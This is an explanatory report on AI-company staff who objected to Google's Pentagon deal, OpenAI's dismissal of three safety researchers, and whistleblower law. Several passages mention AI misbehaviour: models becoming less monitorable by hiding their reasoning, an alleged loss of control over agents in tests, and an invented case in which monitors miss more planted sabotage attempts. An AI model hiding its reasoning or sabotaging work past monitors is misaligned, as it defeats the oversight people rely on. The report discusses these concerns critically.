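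On 26 February Turner posted in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff, urging the industry to stand by Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner believed Google discouraged open organising in its large channels, so he noted their names and wrote to them privately about a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed it. Unlike the Maven petition, it was addressed to Dean and asked him to use his influence. Turner wanted Dean to know he would have support.

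In March a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, organised a court brief from AI professionals supporting Anthropic's case. Turner persuaded several colleagues to sign, and Dean signed too, breaking with Google's public silence. The *New York Times* reported on 18 March that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about Google. These officials remembered Maven and feared the company might sign a contract and later back out. This is the best evidence that Turner's campaign affected the negotiations, because it comes from people on the government's side. It suggests he may have caused some delay.

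Senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "any lawful use" clause. He replied with a memo predicting that they would, citing Google's government business and its exposure to antitrust cases. He also spent part of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for if Pichai offered a compromise.

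The proposal contained contract language that would forbid mass profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence. It would also create a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Executives could overrule its advice, but a yearly report to all AI employees would record when they had done so. Turner added some less important provisions that Google could give up in negotiation. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the draft and suggested improvements.

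Turner met Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. After some reminders, one of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. He pressed the senior staff for a decision and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but received no reply.

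Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, Pichai received an open letter against it from more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Turner, who had signed the letter, learned of the contract from a group chat at 11:45 that night. He left Google on 9 June.

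Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that he never threatened to resign, since a threat should have produced at least one binding restriction. That inference is weak, because Dean might have threatened to resign without winning any restrictions. Google also seems to have sought limits. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had proposed conditions similar to Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). Turner knew of one senior person working hard to stop the deal, and there may have been others.

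Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract in more general terms in a memo to staff, saying that the company had worked with defence departments since its early years and did so "proudly". He argued that if Google withdrew, governments would still use AI but might turn to less carefully controlled products, according to Teknófilo's *Google se enorgullece de su acuerdo con el Pentágono*. People who take jobs at AI companies often defend their choice with the same argument. Walker did not explain what had happened to Turner's proposal.

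### What Google agreed to

News reports and critics describe the contract's restrictions differently. IBTimes UK wrote that, unless humans oversee the system, the contract "bars" the Pentagon from using it in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* called it unclear whether there were any restrictions, and Turner maintains that none bind the Pentagon. The contract is not public, and much of the coverage relies on extracts published by The Information.

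In those extracts, quoted by CGTN (2026), the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

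The disagreement is therefore mostly about the words "should not", which sound like a prohibition in ordinary English but in a contract can express a shared expectation without giving either side a remedy if the other ignores it. Experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even with a firm promise, the parties could have disagreed about what human oversight is "appropriate".

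Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract included some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). But Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken these assurances.

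| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's deal, as reported | Google's deal, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Some contractual guarantee, which OpenAI says it later strengthened | "Should not", with no right to veto lawful decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | OpenAI claims the same red line; critics see loopholes | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight |
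| Safety settings | Anthropic builds in restrictions | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to adjust them on request |
| Result | Designation as a supply chain risk | Contract, revised after protests | Contract |

Google may be unable to find out how the Pentagon uses Gemini. The company told Bloomberg that the contract gives the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. These requests normally go to the AI company, which can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that Google will instead install the model inside the military's own isolated network, where Google would not see the requests. If he is right, Google can't apply its test of benefits against harms to individual uses.

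Turner also connects this with loss of control. He argues that on an isolated network, the people able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception may have no training in what to look for. He hopes the military will develop this expertise.

### Resignations and a union drive

Few people left at first. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, announced his resignation in June and called it "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). When Turner published his account in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

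Two more researchers resigned in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" to work at Google DeepMind, objected that Google had too little oversight of its models in classified settings, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google said that staff have channels for raising ethical concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation.

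Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She objected to Project Nimbus as well as the Pentagon contract. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after the contract became public by combining sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal "sick-out". In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm. Turner had worried partly about AI systems escaping human control, but Liguori thought that talk of rogue models distracted people from what executives were choosing to do now.

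She had also spent a year organising. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she helped to arrange a demonstration outside the London office in February and took part in an effort to form a union. On 5 May the organisers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of DeepMind's British staff. They wanted Google to end American and Israeli military use of its AI, restore its 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds.

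Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reported that the workers had voted in April to unionise. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* reported that Google denied any such vote had taken place. Both may be right, since the reported support came from existing union members and Google may have meant a formal ballot of all staff. Organisers also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on certain projects. By October Liguori had concluded that petitions were not enough, and said "We should have gone on strike this year."

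Dean left in August to found a startup with three colleagues. On the same day, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information links it to the Pentagon contract. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the contract, so his departure could not have had the effect Turner wanted in March.

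### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

One explanation is that tech workers had lost bargaining power. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies now hoped to replace some of them with AI. This is more convincing for ordinary engineers than for leading AI researchers, several of whom left Google for competing laboratories in 2026. Leading researchers could have pressured the company if enough of them had threatened to leave, but Turner found hardly anyone willing to.

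Organising had also become harder. The same engineer said that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the new contract, because the company had never clearly announced it. A week after the deal, about 1,000 people had signed the open letter, at most a quarter of the Maven total. The employees in 2018 had also been objecting to a contract that Google would soon have to decide whether to renew, while those in 2026 were trying to stop secret negotiations that could end on any day.

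Immediate revenue only partly explains why Google signed. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, little for a company of Google's size. Google had dropped out of bidding for far more in 2018, and it gave up a chance at the $100 million drone prize two months before it signed. The hope of later business may have mattered more. eMarketer's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate* describes the potential federal revenue as billions of dollars.

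Competitors' behaviour is also an incomplete explanation, because Google withdrew in 2018 even though Microsoft and Amazon already had military contracts. By April 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the clause that Google's employees opposed. Google could present itself as one member of "a broad consortium", as a spokeswoman put it in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. The Pentagon's AI chief also wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier, so Google had less reason to think that its refusal would change what the military did. But Anthropic's example favoured refusal, and in March more than 900 Google employees signed a pledge of solidarity with the company.

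The government's behaviour had changed most. Google's refusal in 2018 lost it business. In 2026, the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping two restrictions, and Hegseth had given AI contractors until July to accept the "any lawful use" clause. Google reportedly asked for limits like Anthropic's and got wording it couldn't enforce, as one would expect if it wanted restrictions but was afraid to insist on them.

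But government pressure can't explain why Google wanted the work. Its leaders had removed the promise on weapons in February 2025, seven months before the Pentagon made its demand of Anthropic, and in January 2026 they told staff that they wanted more national security business. When employees petitioned against Maven in 2018, executives were unsure whether Google should do such work at all. By 2026 they had decided that it should. Employees therefore had a better chance of influencing the terms of the deal than of stopping it, but the Pentagon was least willing to compromise on the terms.

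Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless. He still thinks Google should have turned down the deal, because a second refusal, this time from a company of Google's size, might have encouraged others to resist. Google was probably better able than Anthropic to survive a designation, but it also had more government business to lose.

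## Dismissal, confidentiality and legal protection

Alex Turner campaigned against Google's Pentagon contract for months and kept his job until he chose to leave. OpenAI, by contrast, dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and believe the company punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders.

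### The dismissals at OpenAI

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, describes their jobs as close to the company's most serious safety problems. Korbak studied monitorability, helped find out why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and also worked on the break-in. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made popular.

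The dispute followed a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about its model designs. Its investigators told Balesni that the researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help examine the break-in. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

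Each of them reports a different explanation. Korbak wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that its IT staff had failed to remove her access when she asked nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

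They made three recommendations to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and not use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. It should preserve monitorability, and no frontier company should reduce monitorability further while relying on it for safety. OpenAI should also reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

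OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the researchers about monitorability and outside evaluators. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

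### What the two sides dispute

Neither side denies that Korbak and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang had access to the inbox. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

The main factual dispute is whether sensitive information left the company improperly. Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot see. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. All three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking to The Information, and Korbak and colleagues point out that its article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree. These denials don't fully answer OpenAI's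 public accusation that the researchers mishandled information, because that could mean telling a trusted evaluator too much.

Wang's case is the hardest to understand. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox. It may have objected to how she used it, but it has not said so publicly. The researchers also heard rumours about a memo to the board, but they say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

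The findings of OpenAI's investigation and the rules that applied that summer would help to settle the matter, but OpenAI has published neither. According to the researchers, it was still writing some of the rules at the time. Some of the messages have presumably disappeared, which makes it harder for either side to prove its case. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people. It questioned more employees than the three it fired, and if any of the others had shared similar information and kept their jobs, that would suggest that OpenAI singled out its critics.

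OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes posts in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. This tolerance is some evidence that the dismissals were not simple retaliation, though executives may have become less tolerant after the leak. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also accepts that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal.

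Staff can become more cautious whichever side is right, because they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and people still at OpenAI have a reason not to confirm it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true. All three researchers still regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the agreements, Balesni recalled watching evaluators bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he had asked colleagues why the evaluators needed to bargain after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

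### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 the company told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. The paper covered the models' energy use, the biases in their training data, and their ability to produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would agree a date for leaving if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group to criticise the company's treatment of women and its diversity efforts.

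Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and arrived too late for a proper review. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

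The public knows more about Gebru's case than about the 2026 dismissals because some of the emails came out. They show that she had raised the possibility of leaving and that Google chose the date, but not whether Google would have let her stay if she had written a less critical paper.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to those of Korbak and Balesni. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he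 had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it would have warned him rather than fired him if he had not sent the memo to the board. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

Mowshowitz suggests that this episode may have influenced OpenAI's conduct in 2026, because giving a specific reason for firing Aschenbrenner had made the company look worse. Both Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they removed secrets from a document before seeking outside comments on it. Safety researchers often need such comments, but their employer may disagree with them about what is secret. If many people share documents informally and the company punishes only some of them, it can fire a critic for something others do routinely. But the company may also have a real leak that it can't stop any other way.

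*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes another disputed dismissal, from January 2026. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The timing is suspicious but is weak evidence by itself, because someone whose job is to object to launches will often have objected to one shortly before any dismissal.

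### How contracts and shares restrain speech

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although nearly $2 million was at stake. After the news site Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

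In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, signed and published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They asked companies to support open criticism and not to prohibit criticism about risk. They also asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

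Confidentiality agreements restrict which facts employees can disclose, so the public may hear a warning without the evidence for it. For example, an employee may be free to say that AI could kill everyone, but not that the company's next model hid its reasoning in 30 of 1,000 tests. Companies do need some secrecy, because attackers could exploit a published weakness and less careful rivals could use a stolen design. But the agreements are usually broad, they continue after the employee leaves, and the company is normally the first to judge what they cover.

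Non-disparagement agreements restrict criticism, even when it is based only on public facts. A former employee bound by one could not safely call her old employer's published safety framework weak. If the agreement is secret, outsiders may take her silence for approval.

Unvested shares discourage employees from speaking out even if they haven't promised to stay silent. Suppose an engineer owns vested shares worth $2 million and expects another $3 million over the next three years. If the company dismisses her for giving a warning, she loses the $3 million, even if her contract allowed the warning. An exit agreement like Kokotajlo's would have put her vested $2 million at risk too. OpenAI's 2024 policy change protected vested shares like his, but it could not protect unvested ones.

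The restraints are stronger in combination. An engineer who is unsure whether a fact is confidential will probably keep quiet if a mistake could cost her $3 million.

### The law for company employees

Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. A whistleblower can therefore claim protection only if a law covers her job, the information she disclosed and the person she told. The table sets out the main rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

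| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
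| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected breach of the law | Government, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
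| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Remedies under national law |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law, security vulnerabilities, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company or the federal government | Reinstatement and back pay, if Congress passes it |

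California's SB 53 is the only state or federal law in force written specifically for staff at frontier AI companies, and it covers few of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law does not cover an engineer who makes training faster if managing risk is not part of her job, even if she is the first to notice a fault. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

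The burden of proof is more favourable to employees. If a covered employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, and some of their internal warnings might count as protected. Their messages to Greenblatt would not, because he was neither a public official nor a superior. A court would need much of the evidence now missing from the public record, especially how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information.

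A suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November could make more warnings count as reports of illegal conduct. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies, and it relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. If the courts accept that reasoning, an employee who reports dangerous tests can more easily say that she suspected a breach of the law, and so claim protection under California's general rule.

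The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but refused to give details. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 names the attorney general as a recipient for such reports, but an employee must still meet its other conditions to be protected.

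New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 contained no whistleblower protection. Employees in New York can instead rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a serious danger even if nothing illegal has happened. They must make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies and some other cases.

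The European rules cover more people, and they make the employer prove that a dismissal after a protected report had another cause. The report must concern a suspected breach of the law, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a serious danger could be a breach. A worker may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. National courts apply these protections, and an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use them against an American employer. A separate British law covers staff at Google DeepMind's London office and protects some reports that a person's health or safety is in danger.

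The federal bill would close the largest gap in American law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that its standard of a "substantial and specific" danger is well established, since federal employees have used it for decades and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Companies could reasonably worry that ordinary disagreements about a model's future behaviour will turn into lawsuits. The standard excludes some of these disagreements, and the bill protects reports to the authorities without giving staff a general right to publish trade secrets.

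Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it without a full debate. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A Senate vote to begin debating that bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the debate had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

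Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. This matters to employees because a federal law that overrode every state AI law could remove SB 53's protections without replacing them.

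Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company's shares began trading in November. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, so a researcher who reasonably believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a model's safety would be protected in reporting it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can also pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, whereas Grassley's bill offers no reward. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the SEC. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements kept staff from contacting it. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

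### Military staff and contractors

Defence employees already have the broader standard that Grassley wants for AI companies. Service members, civilian officials and contractors' employees may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without identifying a broken law. They can report it directly to members of Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the department and reports to both the secretary and Congress. A commander may not forbid a service member from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress.

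A service member who suffers retaliation can complain to an inspector general and ask a board to correct her record, but generally cannot sue. A civilian official can go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, and then to a board that hears federal employment cases. A contractor's employee can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and can take the case to a federal court if the department rejects it or does not decide within 210 days.

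This last protection might help some staff at AI companies. The law on defence contractors does not explicitly require the danger to come from the contract, so an engineer at a company that sells AI to the Pentagon could try to use it for a warning about another model, but she could well fail. Some of the Pentagon's AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, flexible purchases made outside the ordinary contracting rules, which the law less clearly covers.

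Inspectors general also depend partly on the leaders they investigate. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Pete Hegseth later ordered changes to the complaints system, which he said people had turned into a weapon. Defense Daily reported that in November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with the White House on those requests (website item beside *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). The order concerns requests to companies, but it could also discourage a contractor's employees from speaking to a congressional committee.

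A whistleblower whose evidence is classified can lawfully tell far fewer people. She may take it to an inspector general or a congressional committee through authorised channels. Giving it to a journalist, an outside evaluator or a lawyer without clearance can be a crime, whatever her motive. A civilian official may be able to tell the press about an unclassified danger if no statute forbids it, but the most convincing evidence about a weapon is often classified. Bob Peurifoy's briefing of Senator Glenn at Sandia was one of the few ways such evidence could reach someone outside the weapons programme.

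The department can also end a career by withdrawing a person's security clearance. The law forbids doing this in retaliation, but under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, the board that hears federal employment cases normally cannot review whether the withdrawal was justified. The employee has to rely mainly on internal appeals and inspectors general.

A pending Senate bill, S. 5601, would make large AI suppliers tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. If Congress passed the bill, an employee who knew her company had hidden such a risk could report a breach of the law, although the bill itself is not a whistleblower law. The bill would also ask suppliers to describe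 how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, which could make employees more cautious about outside contacts.

### An engineer who fears a lawful danger

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco makes training faster at a frontier AI company. She learns that the company's next model will do most of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. In her tests, the company's monitors catch 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage by the present model, but only 40 of 100 by the new one. The company plans to give the new model access to its own code. No law requires readable reasoning, and the company has never promised it. (The case is invented.)

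The table shows whether the law would protect her from dismissal for reporting the danger, and how that would vary with her job or location.

| What she does | Works on training speed in California | Works on safety in California | Works on training speed in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her manager | No | Possibly, under SB 53 | Possibly, under the general law |
| Reports it to the state attorney general | No | Possibly, under SB 53 | Possibly, usually after telling the company |
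| Sends the results to METR without permission | No | No | No |
| Gives the results to a journalist | No | No | No |

A lawyer could tell her only that she might be protected. Under SB 53, a safety researcher with the same results would need reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a specific danger of catastrophe. A fall from 95 to 40 shows that the monitors are worse, but not that more than 50 people could die. She would also need grounds to believe, for example, that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and that nothing else would stop it from reaching the internet. In New York she would have to show a substantial and specific danger, but it could be smaller.

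The Californian engineer's position could change if the company had told the public that its monitors caught nearly all sabotage by the new model, because she could then report a suspected false statement. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general law would protect her for reporting a breach, whatever her job. If she worked for the same company in Paris, she could argue that the company had neglected a systemic risk under the AI Act by weakening its monitors. If she were a civilian tester at the Pentagon, she could report the danger itself to an inspector general, but she would have to keep any classified results within authorised channels.

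If she had only the original facts, she would have to decide whether to warn her manager without legal protection. She could use the company's complaints channel and keep a dated record of what she reported, stored somewhere the company's rules allow. She should consult a lawyer before showing anyone a confidential document, because federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only reports of suspected illegality. Copying files to her personal account as evidence would be particularly risky, since the company could dismiss her for that alone.

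## Staying or resigning in protest

An employee who has warned her managers without success can keep arguing or leave. Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that managers take a complaint more seriously if they believe the person making it might leave. But once she leaves, she can no longer complain from inside, and the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving bad service despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to lorries, and the railway could do without them because it had public money.

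### A safety team of ten

Suppose ten safety researchers ask their company to delay a release by a month, which would cost it $40 million. Replacing one of them would cost $5 million in recruitment and lost work. If the executives think each researcher has a 20% chance of resigning over a refusal, they expect to lose two people and $10 million, so they refuse. If they put the chance at 90%, they expect to lose $45 million. They agree to the delay, and nobody has to leave. (The numbers are invented.)

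Now suppose the executives refuse and three of the ten team members resign. Four of the ten were outspoken, and each had a 50% chance of objecting to any given dangerous plan. The six quieter members had a 5% chance each. If they decide independently, the full team had a 95% chance of raising at least one objection. That chance falls to 63% if the three who leave are all outspoken, but barely changes if they are all quiet. The team's next threat will probably be weaker too, because fewer people can make it and the executives know that the remaining seven stayed last time.

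The resignations could also help the seven who stay. Executives who thought a walkout unlikely may take the possibility more seriously, and outsiders may ask why three safety researchers left at once. Neither will happen if the three leave quietly and say only that they want a new challenge.

### Reasons to stay

Hirschman noticed that people who leave an organisation do not always escape the harm it does. A customer who dislikes a car can buy another make, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. An AI researcher who resigns would likewise still be exposed to a disaster her old company caused. She may therefore feel she has to stay to prevent the worst, and feel this more strongly as the company gets worse. Hirschman saw that this reasoning can keep people in place indefinitely. He described officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam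 War but stayed. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, expecting their objections and discounting them.

In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, a reader asked whether Shlegeris's argument meant that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who left AI companies partly because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. Most had not criticised the company publicly. They had found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills.

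Others in the discussion disagreed about how many departures were protests. One thought only one or two people had left a leading company over its safety policies, while another counted about six who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee cited distrust of the leadership, but not the safety policies, as a significant reason for leaving. In this person's view, many policies that safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show, including some the former employee had once supported.

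One participant argued that people who quit knew more about their chances of making models safer than anyone advising them to stay, so their departure is evidence that staying was achieving little. The participant acknowledged that some of them might have cited safety because it sounds better than poor performance. Shlegeris's advice is most persuasive for someone installing safeguards that nobody else at the company would install, and much less so for someone whose job is to write warnings that managers ignore.

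### Reasons to leave

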